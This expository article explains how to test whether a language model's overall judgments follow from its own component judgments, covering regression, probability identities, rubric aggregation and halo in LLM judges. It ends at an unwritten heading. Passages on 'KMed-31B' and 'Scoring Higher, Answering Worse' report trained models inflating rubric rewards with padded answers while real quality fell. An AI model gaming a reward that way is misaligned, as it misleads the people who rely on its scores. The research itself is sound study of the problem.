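# Checking whether a language model's overall judgments follow from its own component judgments

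## The question and the ideas it needs

To check a language model's overall judgment against its component judgments, we ask the model about a whole case and about the parts of that case, then see whether the answers fit together. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce text in response to a request, called a prompt. Suppose a company uses one to grade its help desk's replies. In the prompt, the company asks for a mark from 1 to 10 on each of four criteria, and then for a mark on the reply as a whole. The model gives one reply 9 for correctness, 8 for completeness, 9 for clarity and 8 for politeness, but 4 overall.

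Even without reading the reply, we can tell that something is off, because any weighted average of those four marks lies between 8 and 9, yet the overall mark is 4. Perhaps the reply ran to three pages and the four criteria don't cover length. Perhaps a single flaw should make the overall mark low however good the rest is, though then one of the four marks should also have been low. Or the 4 may be partly noise, and the same request in slightly different words would have produced a 7. The general question is whether a model's overall judgment follows from its own judgments of the parts and, if not, how far and in what pattern it departs from them.

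The *overall verdict* is the judgment a model gives on the whole case, here the 4. A *component judgment* is a judgment the same model gives on one part of the case, such as the 9 for clarity. A *combination rule* is a function that takes a set of component judgments and returns the verdict they imply. The *implied verdict* is the result of applying that rule to the model's own component judgments, which is 8.5 if the rule is a plain average. The *gap* is the overall verdict minus the implied verdict, which in this case is −4.5 points.

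How open the rule is to dispute depends on the kind of verdict. For a quality score, someone has to choose how to weigh correctness against politeness, because neither logic nor arithmetic settles it. For a probability, the rule is often a theorem. For example, the probability that two events both happen equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Logic can also constrain a yes-or-no verdict. If a contract binds only when both parties have signed, a model cannot consistently judge that the contract is binding and that the buyer never signed. Risk levels and decisions depend on both probabilities and stakes, and it would take an unusual threshold to label a project with a 2% chance of a trivial loss "high risk".

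A *judge* is a language model that scores or compares texts. The user writes a prompt containing the text, the criteria and the scale, and a script extracts the number from the reply. The usual test of a judge is whether it agrees with people. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced one human annotator at a time with a model and measured whether agreement within the group changed. The model was statistically indistinguishable from a person on film ratings, but they could not establish this for fact-checking labels.

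A test of that sort needs human labels, but comparing a model's overall judgment with its own component judgments requires neither labels nor correct answers. The comparison therefore works on questions whose answers nobody knows yet (will this firm default within five years?) and on questions that may never have an agreed answer (how good is this essay?). It also matters because people read the component scores as an explanation of the overall score. A manager who sees "correctness 9, politeness 3, overall 5" will assume the 3 explains the 5 and coach the agent on politeness. That coaching is wasted if the 5 had another cause.

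### Coherence, accuracy, calibration, faithfulness

*Coherence* is agreement among a model's own judgments under a stated rule, while accuracy is agreement with the facts. A model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to a strike, 0.9 to the factory closing if there is a strike, and 0.81 to both is coherent, but it may be badly wrong because a strike was never likely. A model may also give a correct answer that conflicts with its other judgments, such as saying that 18 is divisible by six and then denying that it is even.

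A model is calibrated if, over many forecasts, events happen about as often as it predicts, so about 70% of the events it gives a probability of 70% should happen. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a model that answers 0.3 every day is calibrated, even though it can't tell a wet day from a dry one. If on Tuesday it also gives 0.8 to rain before noon, its forecasts are incoherent, because rain before noon can't be more likely than rain at any time that day. The strike forecaster multiplies its probabilities correctly, so it would still be coherent if events it rates at 0.81 happened half the time, but it would not be calibrated.

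Stated reasons are *faithful* when they are what produced the verdict. Coherence can be evidence about faithfulness, but a judge can have either one without the other. A judge could compute an overall mark of 8 first and then generate criterion marks that average 8. Those marks would be coherent with the overall mark but would not explain it. Now suppose the help-desk judge's written comment complains about the reply's length. If the length did produce the overall mark of 4, the comment is faithful, even though the four criterion marks still imply 8.5.

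### Regression, R-squared and log-odds

When nobody has stated the combination rule, one can estimate it from many cases. The standard tool is linear regression, which finds the weights that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the verdicts and the weighted sums of the inputs. The University of Pennsylvania's *Guessing means* has a small example with six students, each with two marks, P and M, and a judgment, J, from a human grader.

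| Student | P | M | Grader's J | J from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 91 | 89.8 |
| 2 | 80 | 90 | 84 | 84.9 |
| 3 | 70 | 90 | 79 | 80.0 |
| 4 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70.0 |
| 5 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 50.2 |
| 6 | 50 | 80 | 66 | 65.2 |

The regression gives J = 0.50 × M + 0.49 × P + 0.76. One more point on either mark raises the grader's judgment by about half a point, so the grader behaves as if it were averaging the two marks.

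R-squared measures how closely the equation reproduces the grader's overall judgments. The squared differences between the six judgments and their mean of 73.3 add up to about 1,067, and the equation's squared errors add up to about 4. R-squared is one minus the ratio of the second sum to the first, here 0.996. A value of 1 means the equation reproduces every judgment exactly, and 0 means it does no better than guessing the mean each time. Fitting three adjustable numbers to only six cases will inflate R-squared for almost any equation, so careful studies test the fitted weights on cases the regression did not use. Older papers tend to report the square root, R, which makes the fit look better. For example, an R-squared of 0.64 is an R of 0.80.

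Differences between probabilities need a different measure. Suppose a model gives a bill a 0.7 chance of passing the lower house, a 0.3 chance of passing the upper house if it gets that far, and a 0.35 chance of passing both. The implied verdict is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is 0.14 below the model's stated 0.35. But a difference of 0.14 matters much more near 0 or 1 than near 0.5. Comparing log-odds corrects for this. The log-odds of an event with probability p are the natural logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p).

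- For 0.35 the odds are 0.35/0.65 = 0.538, and the log-odds are −0.619.
- For 0.21 the odds are 0.21/0.79 = 0.266, and the log-odds are −1.325.

The gap is therefore 0.706, so the odds are about twice what the components imply. If the two probabilities had been 0.15 and 0.01, which are also 0.14 apart, the gap would have been 2.86 and the odds more than seventeen times what the components imply. A probability of 0.5 is zero on this scale, and lower probabilities are negative.

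### How psychologists ran the check on people

Psychologists have fitted equations like the grader's to human judgments since the 1950s, mostly using the lens model, which Egon Brunswik set out in 1952. A doctor predicting whether a patient will relapse relies on cues, such as test results and symptoms, and her judgment is some function of them. The true outcome is another function of the same cues, and she is accurate to the extent that the two functions match. The marks the six students later got follow 0.71 × M + 0.33 × P − 2.3. The grader gave M and P equal weight, although M should have had about twice the weight of P. The grader's judgments still correlate at 0.97 with the real marks, so accurate judgments are only weak evidence that the weights are right.

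Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled half a century of such studies using an identity called the lens model equation:

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √((1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²))

Here r is the correlation between judgment and truth. Re and Rs are the R values of two regressions on the cues, one predicting the truth and the other predicting the person's judgments. G is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions, and C is the correlation between what each leaves unexplained. Rs is the interesting term for coherence because it measures how closely a person's judgments follow *some* fixed linear rule. Rs averaged 0.80 across 259 task settings and almost 320,000 judgments (the journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), reports 249 settings). Accuracy (r) averaged 0.55. Replacing each person with the equation fitted to their judgments would have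 raised accuracy to 0.64, since the equation applies the same policy every time.

People's verdicts therefore look fairly close to weighted sums of the cues, with roughly a third of the variation unexplained. The unexplained part combines the effects of cues the researchers missed, rules that are not weighted sums, and inconsistency. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* criticizes the earlier syntheses for not properly correcting for measurement error, which can distort these averages and the apparent differences between studies.

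*Policy capturing* is the estimation of one person's weights from repeated judgments. *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) gave an early and unusually careful account. Two of Hoffman's raters judged the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information, then repeated the task several days later. A weighted sum predicted one rater's judgments with an R of 0.948 and the other's with an R of 0.829. After Hoffman corrected for each rater's inconsistency between the two rounds, the weighted sum accounted for everything systematic in the first rater's judgments but left 17.7% of the variation in the second's unexplained.

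Hoffman did not claim to have found out how the first rater thought. He wrote that even with perfect prediction, one cannot conclude that "the mental process has been 'discovered'". In his example, judgments that equal X + Y also equal the square root of X² + Y² + 2XY, as long as the sum is positive, so no amount of data on the judgments will show which formula a person "uses". The word "paramorphic" in his title comes from mineralogy. Aragonite and calcite are both calcium carbonate, so the same chemical formula describes both correctly but does not show how their crystal structures differ. Similarly, a fitted equation can describe a person's judgments correctly without showing the mental process that produced them.

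The problem is worse when inputs correlate with each other. Hoffman described a case in which the judgment correlates 0.40 with one input and not at all with a second, while the two inputs correlate 0.707. Regression gives the second input a weight of −0.566, and would do so even if the rater had never seen it. A judge's criterion scores often correlate heavily, partly through *halo*, the influence of a general impression on scores that are meant to be separate. A fitted weight therefore can't be taken directly as the importance the judge attached to a criterion.

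### Do people know their own weights?

Hoffman also asked his raters to divide 100 points among the pieces of information according to how much each had counted. The rater whose judgments the equation predicted almost perfectly was off on three of the nine weights, while the rater it predicted less well reported weights close to the fitted ones. A third rater, a counselling psychologist who rated people's sociability from eight personality scales, described an elaborate method in which some scales mattered only in pairs and only at their extremes. An equation Hoffman built from that description reached an R of 0.88, while a simple weighted sum reached 0.91. The psychologist had also overstated the weight of both paired terms. Hoffman pointed out that this case involved only one person.

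Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the existing studies in 1971 and reported "serious discrepancies" between the weights people state and the weights regression recovers from their judgments. The review became a standard citation for the view that people lack insight into their own judgments. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977) presented it alongside Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's broader claim, based on six experiments, that people are unaware of the factors that affect their judgments.

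The psychologist Ward Edwards called the 1971 review "magnificent" in *Bayesian and Regression Models of Human Information Processing* (Edwards, 1971), but he later disputed its conclusion. *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions* (John and Edwards, 1978) argued that much of the discrepancy came from how weight was measured. Some studies had compared stated weights with the share of variance each cue explains, which depends on the square of the cue's effect. If one cue moves a judgment three times as far as another, a person might fairly report weights of 75 and 25, while the variance measure gives 90 and 10. Berndt Brehmer and a colleague ran an experiment in which people were told the true ratio of the weights and then made judgments. The results suggested that people do mean the size of the effect when they speak of weight.

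John and Edwards concluded that few discrepancies remained, which is too favorable a summary of the studies they list. In one study, stated and fitted weights for valuing shares correlated at 0.79 among students but only 0.34 among working stockbrokers, possibly because long practice had made the brokers' evaluations automatic. Another study tried seven ways of asking for weights. With three attributes, the stated weights captured between 88% and 95% of the variance that the best-fitting weights captured. With seven attributes, they captured between 68% and 79%. These results suggest that stated and fitted weights match only partly, that the match gets worse as the number of attributes grows, and that how close it appears depends on the index used.

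*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studies 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities of an AI answer mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers. People who prioritised a quality favoured answers from models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on a text measure of that quality. Chen and colleagues say a poor match between stated priorities and ratings can come from a lack of insight, inconsistent judgment, or a researcher measuring something other than what the person meant.

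Policy capturing can be applied to language models with little change. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, fitted weights to the decisions of ten models on 1,000 fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights and compared them with weights fitted to the court's own decisions. The models' agreement with the court ranged from −0.21 to 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. They did the same with five models on loan applications, half of which were good risks. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of the applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%, yet both were right about half the time, so accuracy alone would not have shown how different their policies were.

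Those regressions used features of the cases as inputs. A researcher can instead ask the model to judge each part and use its answers as the inputs. This makes the last of Chen and colleagues' explanations less plausible, because the model has rated the same qualities that the rule combines. Inconsistency is also easier to measure. Hoffman had to wait days before his raters could judge the same profiles afresh, but a language model can answer the same question a hundred times in separate conversations, with no memory of its earlier answers.

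## Deciding what the component judgments imply

A gap counts as an error only to the extent that the combination rule binds the model. Nobody told the help-desk judge to average its four marks, for example, so an overall mark that differs from their average isn't necessarily an error. Before measuring a gap, a tester therefore has to decide what kind of rule links the parts to the whole. The rule may be an identity, which holds by definition; a rule stated in the prompt; a partial constraint, which excludes some verdicts without picking one; or only a pattern estimated from the model's other verdicts.

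The same example can show how these differ. A city is planning a tram line, and a model gives three probabilities:

- 0.6 that the city council approves the line (A)
- 0.5 that the national government pays for it (B), given that the council approves
- 0.7 that trams are running by 2035 (C), given approval and payment

In a separate conversation, the model gives a probability of 0.35 that all three happen. The component probabilities multiply to 0.21, so the gap is about 0.71 in log-odds, the same as for the bill in the two houses.

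### Identities

The chain rule of probability covers this case exactly:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Multiplying the probabilities follows from what "given" means and doesn't depend on any opinion about trams. Out of 100 equally likely futures, the council approves the tram line in 60, the government pays in half of those 60, and trams run in 70% of the remaining 30, which leaves 21.

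The mismatch therefore proves that the model's four numbers can't all be right, whatever happens to the tram line, though 0.35 need not be the wrong one. It would fit the components if either the government's chance of paying were 0.83 instead of 0.5 or the council's approval were certain. Changing only the last component would not work, because it would have to rise to 1.17.

The law of total probability is another identity, which splits an event by whether something else happens. For example, the chance that trams run is the chance that they run with government money plus the chance that they run without it. Logical entailment gives an equally strict inequality: trams can't be more likely to have started by 2035 than by 2040. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built ten checks from relations like these in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, and scored each violation by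 the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model.

### Rules that the prompt stipulates

Logic does not determine how component judgments combine into a quality score, but the person writing the prompt can supply a rule. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which uses judges' scores to train other models, describes two ways to produce the overall score. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion separately and a program computes the weighted sum, so the overall score always follows from the component judgments. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees all the criteria with labels for their importance and returns a single number. That number could differ from a weighted sum of the judge's component judgments, but the difference would break no instruction, because the prompt leaves the combining to the judge.

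A gap is a failure to follow instructions only when the prompt states the formula and tells the model to apply it. If the prompt for the tram line had ended with "multiply your three probabilities and report the result", 0.35 would be a mistake even if multiplying made no sense for those three numbers. That mistake would not show that the model is confused about trams, and applying a bad formula correctly would not make its judgment about them any better.

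Stipulated rules often include more than a weighted sum. *InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025) tests chatbots that support people caring for relatives, and weights five dimensions: safety 20%, compliance with medical-advice law 15%, trauma-informed style 15%, belonging 34% and memory 16%. It also has an "autofail" rule, which sets the score to zero if the chatbot misses an explicit crisis signal or offers a diagnosis. A conversation that earns 90% on every dimension therefore scores 0 instead of 90 if the chatbot offers a single diagnosis.

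Even the person who writes such a rule may not apply it consistently. Madad reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the medical-advice rules in most of the 17 scenarios. If the autofail had set those scenarios to zero, the model's average would be below 50%. The published average is 65.4%, so the averages appear to leave out the autofail. A tester who wants to know whether a model obeys a stated rule should recompute the implied verdict instead of relying on a published total.

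All-or-nothing rules also magnify errors in the component judgments. In *Autorubric* (2026), two judge models checked the same research answers against 931 criteria and gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time. One disputed verdict shifts a weighted sum of many criteria slightly, but it can decide the overall judgment if failing that criterion fails the whole answer.

The usual stipulated rule for risk is likelihood times severity. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) asks assessors for bands rather than exact figures, such as a likelihood or a severity to within a factor of ten. The rule then gives a range instead of a single figure. If a model puts the chance of an accident between 1% and 10% and the damage between $1 million and $10 million, the expected loss lies anywhere from $10,000 to $1 million. An overall figure of $5 million would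 therefore be inconsistent with those judgments, though $500,000 would fit.

Medical reviewers use a rule that leaves room for judgment. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) describes RoB 2, a tool for rating how far a clinical trial's result might mislead. Reviewers rate five domains, such as randomization and missing data, as "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk". The overall rating is normally the worst of the five, but several domains with "some concerns" may add up to "high risk". Reviewers may also override a proposed rating if they write down why, but they may not add a sixth domain. A trial rated "high risk" in one domain and "low risk" overall therefore breaks the rule unless the reviewers justify it. The rule does allow an overall rating of "high risk" for a trial with "some concerns" in three domains.

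*Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) reports every rating that OpenAI's o3 model gave when applying this tool to 50 trials. In all 50, o3's overall rating equals its worst domain rating. The original medical reviews contain two exceptions to this rule. One trial is rated "low" overall despite a "high" and a "some concerns", and another is rated "low" despite a "some concerns". Although o3 followed the rule every time, many of its domain ratings differed from a human panel's, and its overall rating matched the panel's on only 46% of the trials.

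### Partial constraints and the Fréchet bounds

Suppose the three questions about the tram line had left out the word "given", so that the model stated P(A) = 0.6, P(B) = 0.5 and P(C) = 0.7. The chain rule no longer applies, because it needs conditional probabilities. The three numbers still limit the answer, and we can see how using the 100 futures.

The government pays in 50 of the 100 futures, and all three events can happen only in those 50, so the probability of all three can't exceed 0.5. It equals 0.5 if the council approves and the trams run in all 50.

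For the lower limit, count the failures. The council refuses in 40 futures, the government refuses in 50, and trams fail to run in 30. That makes 120 failures to spread over 100 futures, which is enough to spoil every one. For example, the council could refuse in futures 1 to 40 and the government in futures 41 to 90, while the trams fail in futures 91 to 100 and in 20 of the others. The probability of all three would then be 0. By shifting the overlaps one can get any value in between. The general statement is

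max(0, P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − 2) ≤ P(A and B and C) ≤ min(P(A), P(B), P(C))

These limits are called the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who derived them in 1935. How close together they are depends on the component probabilities. If three events each have an unconditional probability of 0.9, each fails to happen in 10 of 100 possible futures. Those failures affect at most 30 futures, so the probability that all three events happen must lie between 0.7 and 0.9.

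For the tram line the range runs from 0 to 0.5, so 0.35 is coherent. Multiplying the three unconditional probabilities would give an overall probability of 0.21, but that assumes the events are independent. Independence isn't among the model's judgments, and it probably doesn't hold, since a government is more likely to pay for a line that the council wants. A check that assumed it could report a contradiction when the model's own judgments are consistent.

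A verdict outside the bounds is as clear an error as a broken chain rule, but the range is so wide that a verdict inside it is weak evidence of anything. Paleka and colleagues' results for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, partly reflect the width of the range. On two sets of questions, the model's probabilities for "A and B" broke the bounds in 23% and 24% of cases, while its two-step chains failed in 41% and 66% and its three-step chains in 30% and 54%. But its probabilities for "A or B" broke the corresponding bounds in 48% of cases on both sets, so a looser constraint does not guarantee fewer violations.

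Rankings provide another partial constraint. If one option is better than another on every criterion, the model should not rank it lower overall. Suppose the model's conditional probabilities for a second city's tram line are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, each higher than the first city's. The second line must then have a higher chance of completing the whole chain. If the model puts that chance at 0.30 for the second city and 0.35 for the first, it has contradicted itself, and a tester can see this without multiplying anything. The same test works for essays or help-desk replies, even if no one has agreed on how to weight the criteria. It assumes that the list of criteria is complete and that more of each is always better. A help-desk reply that scores higher on all four criteria may still deserve a lower mark for its length if length is not one of them.

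### Rules estimated from the data

A language model's departure from a rule that a researcher estimated by regression proves very little by itself, because the equation may have the wrong form or omit a factor that affected the model's judgment.

In Gandhi and colleagues' study, the human panel's overall rating equals its worst domain rating in all but three of the 50 trials. Each of those three had at least three domains with "some concerns" and none with "high risk", and the panel rated all three "high" overall. It never did so for a trial with only two concerns. The rule that three concerns make a high risk therefore fits all 50 trials, but it is inferred from only three cases, and the RoB 2 guidance contains no such threshold. If the panel's next trial had three minor concerns and a milder overall rating, the inferred rule would be wrong, but the panel would not have been inconsistent.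 We also can't tell whether o3 has the same threshold, because it never gave a trial three concerns without also rating another domain "high".

An equation can fit a model's forecasts well even if those forecasts are incoherent. Suppose that across 200 planned tram lines, the model's final probability exceeds the product of its components by 0.6 log-odds on average. An equation fitted to those forecasts would include this excess and predict about 0.33 for this line. The model's 0.35 would then look normal, even though it violates the chain rule.

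### Wording, omitted routes and omitted criteria

Many apparent contradictions come from the questions. Suppose the model misread only the second tram question, taking it to be about the government's decision in general, so that 0.5 is an unconditional probability. Suppose also that the government would never pay for a line the council had rejected. Then the government pays only if the council approves, and the chance of all three events is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The model's final answer would be right, and a tester who also multiplied by 0.6 would be counting the council's vote twice.

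"Suppose the council has approved the line. What is the probability that the government then pays for it?" is much harder to misread. The events must also stay the same across questions. If the component question asks about trams running by 2035 and the final question gives no date, the final answer should be higher. Paleka and colleagues generated their linked questions with a language model, so they had to guard against such mismatches. They computed the deadlines by rule and used another model call to reject sets of questions whose detailed terms were not logically related as intended.

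A different misunderstanding arises if the final question was "Will trams be running by 2035?" Trams might run without government money, if private investors paid, or without the council, if a regional authority overruled it. The law of total probability gives

P(C) = 0.7 × 0.3 + P(C given that A and B do not both happen) × 0.7

where 0.3 is the chance that the council approves and the government pays. The first term is 0.21. For the total to be 0.35, the second must contribute 0.14, so the model is coherent if it gives trams a 20% chance when approval and payment do not both come through. Since that chance could be anything from 0 to 1, any final answer from 0.21 to 0.91 is possible. An answer of 0.15 would still be an error, because the other routes can only add to 0.21.

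In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each about a 50% chance, and multiplied them to get 2%. After Trump had passed four of them, the same method gave him a 25% chance, while prediction markets gave him 74%. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that people don't properly condition each probability on success in the earlier stages, because they fail to imagine how different the world would then look. He says they also leave out other routes to the outcome, and they favor middling probabilities, so listing more stages can push the product for almost anything toward zero.

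Yudkowsky had cited Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works as a flagrant example of the fallacy. (Cryonics is the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them.) Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were conditional, and that he had left out other routes on purpose because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. He also wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, which also multiplies a series of premises, accepts that the worry is real but answers that refusing to break a claim into parts has a drawback too, since it can hide how many conditions must all hold.

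A tester can settle much of this dispute about a model's forecasts by asking the model for the probability of C when the council approves but the government refuses, and again when the council refuses, and including both cases in the sum. A different problem arises if the model avoids extreme probabilities for each stage. Its direct answer may well be more accurate than the product, but the two are still incoherent, and the remedy is to revise the components.

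A list of quality criteria can omit a criterion that matters, just as a list of routes can omit a route. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes training a medical language model in two ways, one using a weighted sum of separately judged criteria as the reward and the other using a single score from a judge that saw the whole list. On one set of health questions, the model trained on the weighted sum scored higher, 56.2 against 50.5, but after an adjustment for length it scored 3.8 against 31.9. Its answers were about twice as long and met 89.6% of the positive criteria, against 72.9%. The developers suggest that a judge giving a single score stops raising it once further points no longer improve the answer. If so, the judge's overall scores already reflected something like concision, and they were better than the weighted sum where the two differed. Adding the criterion "no longer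 than the question needs" to the list would show whether concision explains the differences.

### The defence of holistic judgment

The KMed result supports a broader objection to the method. The argument is that a good judge of essays, diagnoses or job candidates does more than add up marks, so an overall verdict that differs from the sum may be the better one. Parts can interact, and some faults are too serious for anything else to make up for.

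*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) supports the objection with evidence from medical advice. It trained a small model on a reward that added up scores for separately judged criteria. The model's score on criteria of that kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria that weren't used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text.

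The untrained model's answers to 300 cases were then edited to measure how each kind of change affected the reward. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9. Paraphrasing alone changed the reward by about one point, so the effect of removing the most important sentence was roughly the size of noise. If a holistic judge marked an answer down for lacking that recommendation, its score would differ greatly from the weighted sum, and the sum would be at fault.

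Changing only how the criteria were combined helped. Grouping them so that a group earned credit only if every criterion in it was met recovered a third of the lost performance, and having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%. These figures describe models trained with each rule and scored by a language model, so they don't directly measure how well a judge's overall verdicts track quality. They do show that a weighted sum can be a poor account of good judgment.

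In contrast, *From Structure to Validity* (2026) found that, with the criteria and individual judgments held fixed, neither changing the weights nor combining the judgments hierarchically gave consistent improvements. It concludes that the design of the criteria matters more. The two findings may be compatible, because different weights often produce similar totals on ordinary answers, while training pushes a model toward exactly the answers that a bad rule scores too highly.

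The objection has most force against weighted sums and none against the chain rule. Expertise can't make it coherent to hold 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 as properly conditional probabilities and 0.35 for all three events. Elsewhere, the reply is that a legitimate extra consideration can be named and then made a component. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this by adding a failure clause to each group of criteria, a sentence describing something that voids the group however good the rest is, such as delaying urgent care. Training on the rewritten rubric raised the physicians' score to 36.8, about 38% of the way back to where the model started and close to what holistic scoring of the original list had achieved. In this case a written rule captured about as much as the judge's unstated one, but neither captured everything, since both left the model well below its starting score.

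The tester can check the same reply on the tram line. Suppose the model's reply is that 0.35 answers whether trams will run at all, and that private investors could step in. They could do so only if the council approves and the government refuses, which has a probability of 0.3 by the model's own numbers. To raise the implied verdict from 0.21 to 0.35, the chance that trams run in that situation would have to be about 0.47. The tester should ask for that chance in a new conversation, so that the earlier verdict can't influence the answer. If the answer is 0.47, the explanation holds. If it is 0.05, the implied verdict rises only to 0.225, which leaves a gap of 0.62 log-odds unexplained.

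## Asking for the parts and the whole

Starting a new conversation also matters for the original questions about the tram line. If the model can already see its answers of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, it can multiply them and report 0.21, even if it would have answered 0.35 to the same question asked on its own. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on how the tester collects the answers.

### One call or several

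A *call* is one request to a model and the reply to it. A tester can ask for the component judgments and the overall verdict in one call, or ask each question in a separate call.

In a shared call the model can make its answers agree, so a gap of zero shows only that it can apply the rule when it can see the numbers. A large gap is stronger evidence of incoherence, because the conflicting numbers are in the same reply. In separate calls the model can't adjust one answer to fit another, so agreement suggests that the answers come from one stable view. A gap between separate calls is harder to interpret, because it may come from incoherence, chance variation or differences between the prompts.

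The choice also changes the component judgments themselves. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had three fast, cheap judges make 5,003 judgments each on essays, chatbot replies and other texts, once with a call for every criterion and once with the whole list of criteria in one call. Accuracy against human labels mostly stayed about the same. Of 27 comparisons (three judges on nine sets of texts), four showed a clear difference, two in each direction. But many individual judgments changed:

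| Judge | Changed between the two ways of asking | Changed when the same whole-list call was rerun |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% |

The reruns covered about a tenth of the texts. On those texts, the two ways of asking disagreed more often than two identical runs did, by 9.5 percentage points for Luna, 3.5 for Gemini and 10.3 for DeepSeek. The two rounds were eight days apart, so changes to the hosted models may account for some of the extra disagreement. The two ways of asking have similar accuracy, but their individual judgments differ, and a coherence test uses those judgments.

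Judging all the criteria in one call seems to harm small models' judgments most. Zhang, Li and colleagues (*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, 2026) found that a judge with three billion parameters marked more criteria as met when given the whole list, especially those near the beginning and middle. The effect was much weaker in a judge with 20 billion parameters.

### Halo and the essay audit

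The halo effect makes a coherence test too easy to pass. If a judge gives an essay 7 on every criterion, every weighted average of those marks is 7, so an overall mark of 7 is consistent with any set of weights.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo in a pre-registered audit, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed before the data came in. Twelve judges scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam three times each, marking five competencies in a single call each time. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays; the twelfth became unavailable midway.

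People who write well in one respect tend to write well in others, so a correlation between those five marks doesn't by itself show halo. Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that predicts each mark from the quality of the essay as all the raters saw it, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. The residual is the actual mark minus the predicted one. For example, if the model predicts 120 for both grammar and argument and a judge gives 160 for both, each residual is +40. If a judge's residuals rise and fall together over hundreds of essays, something besides the essays' agreed quality is affecting the marks, most likely the judge's general impression of each essay. Sunkavalli measured halo as the average correlation between residuals over the ten pairs of competencies. It ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across the judges, with a mean of 0.26.

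When six of the cheaper judges rescored 125 essays with a separate call for each competency, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with a drop in five of the six. This experiment was not part of the pre-registered plan and covers one kind of essay, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere. Some halo should remain because the judge still reads the whole essay in every call.

In Sunkavalli's audit, the language model judges showed less halo than trained people when both marked the same English essays on the same traits and Sunkavalli fitted one statistical model to both sets of marks. An earlier comparison had suggested the opposite, because the judges' mean of 0.264 on the Brazilian essays exceeded a human figure of 0.148 by slightly more than the margin of 0.10 set in advance. But that human figure came from people marking different essays, in English, on different traits.

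| Essay set | Median judge | Two trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone person on either set. The people's figures were between 0.00 and 0.26 when the statistical model covered only them. The figures therefore depend heavily on who else is in the analysis, and comparing them across studies is meaningless. Sunkavalli treats the question as open, partly because the idea for the second comparison came only after the first result.

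Other evidence suggests that halo is not a fixed trait of language models. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that two LLM judges separated four criteria for summaries about as sharply as experts did, while crowd workers gave nearly the same score on all four.

The audit also compares each judge's overall mark with its component marks. The exam's total is the sum of five marks, so that sum is the overall mark the components imply. In a separate call, eleven judges gave 125 of the essays a single mark out of 1,000. Some judges were harsher when they gave a single mark and others were more lenient, and the average difference reached 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, or roughly 140 points. The single-mark prompt had its own rubric, which may explain part of the difference.

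### Do the component scores measure the components?

Separate calls reduce halo, but they don't guarantee that a score for grammar measures grammar. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, gave three models a separate prompt for each of ten aspects of 140 essays, nearly all by Asian learners of English, and compared the results with scores calibrated from 12 consistent human raters. GPT-4.1's score for the writer's willingness to communicate correlated at only 0.34 with the raters' score for that aspect, while its *overall* score correlated at 0.91. For complexity of language, the figures were 0.85 and 0.93. But Llama 3.1 did better with the specific prompt than with the overall one on complexity and logic.

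This is largely because the human scores for each aspect correlate with the overall score at about 0.98 or higher. A model can therefore match people's marks for logic very well by judging general proficiency and ignoring logic.

Bannò and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test of each learner's profile. They standardize the scores for each aspect, subtract each one from the learner's average, and check whether the model can identify the aspects on which that learner is unusually weak or strong. Guessing would score about 12, and perfect answers would score 100. GPT-4.1 averaged 33.7 for weaknesses and 32.0 for strengths, while a single human rater averaged 31.4 and 34.6. Both did well above chance, but their scores were low.

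The same subtraction is useful before a coherence test. If the component scores hardly differ within a case, the test can't distinguish one set of weights from another, and a small gap is weak evidence that the overall judgment follows from the component judgments.

### Order, scale and rounding

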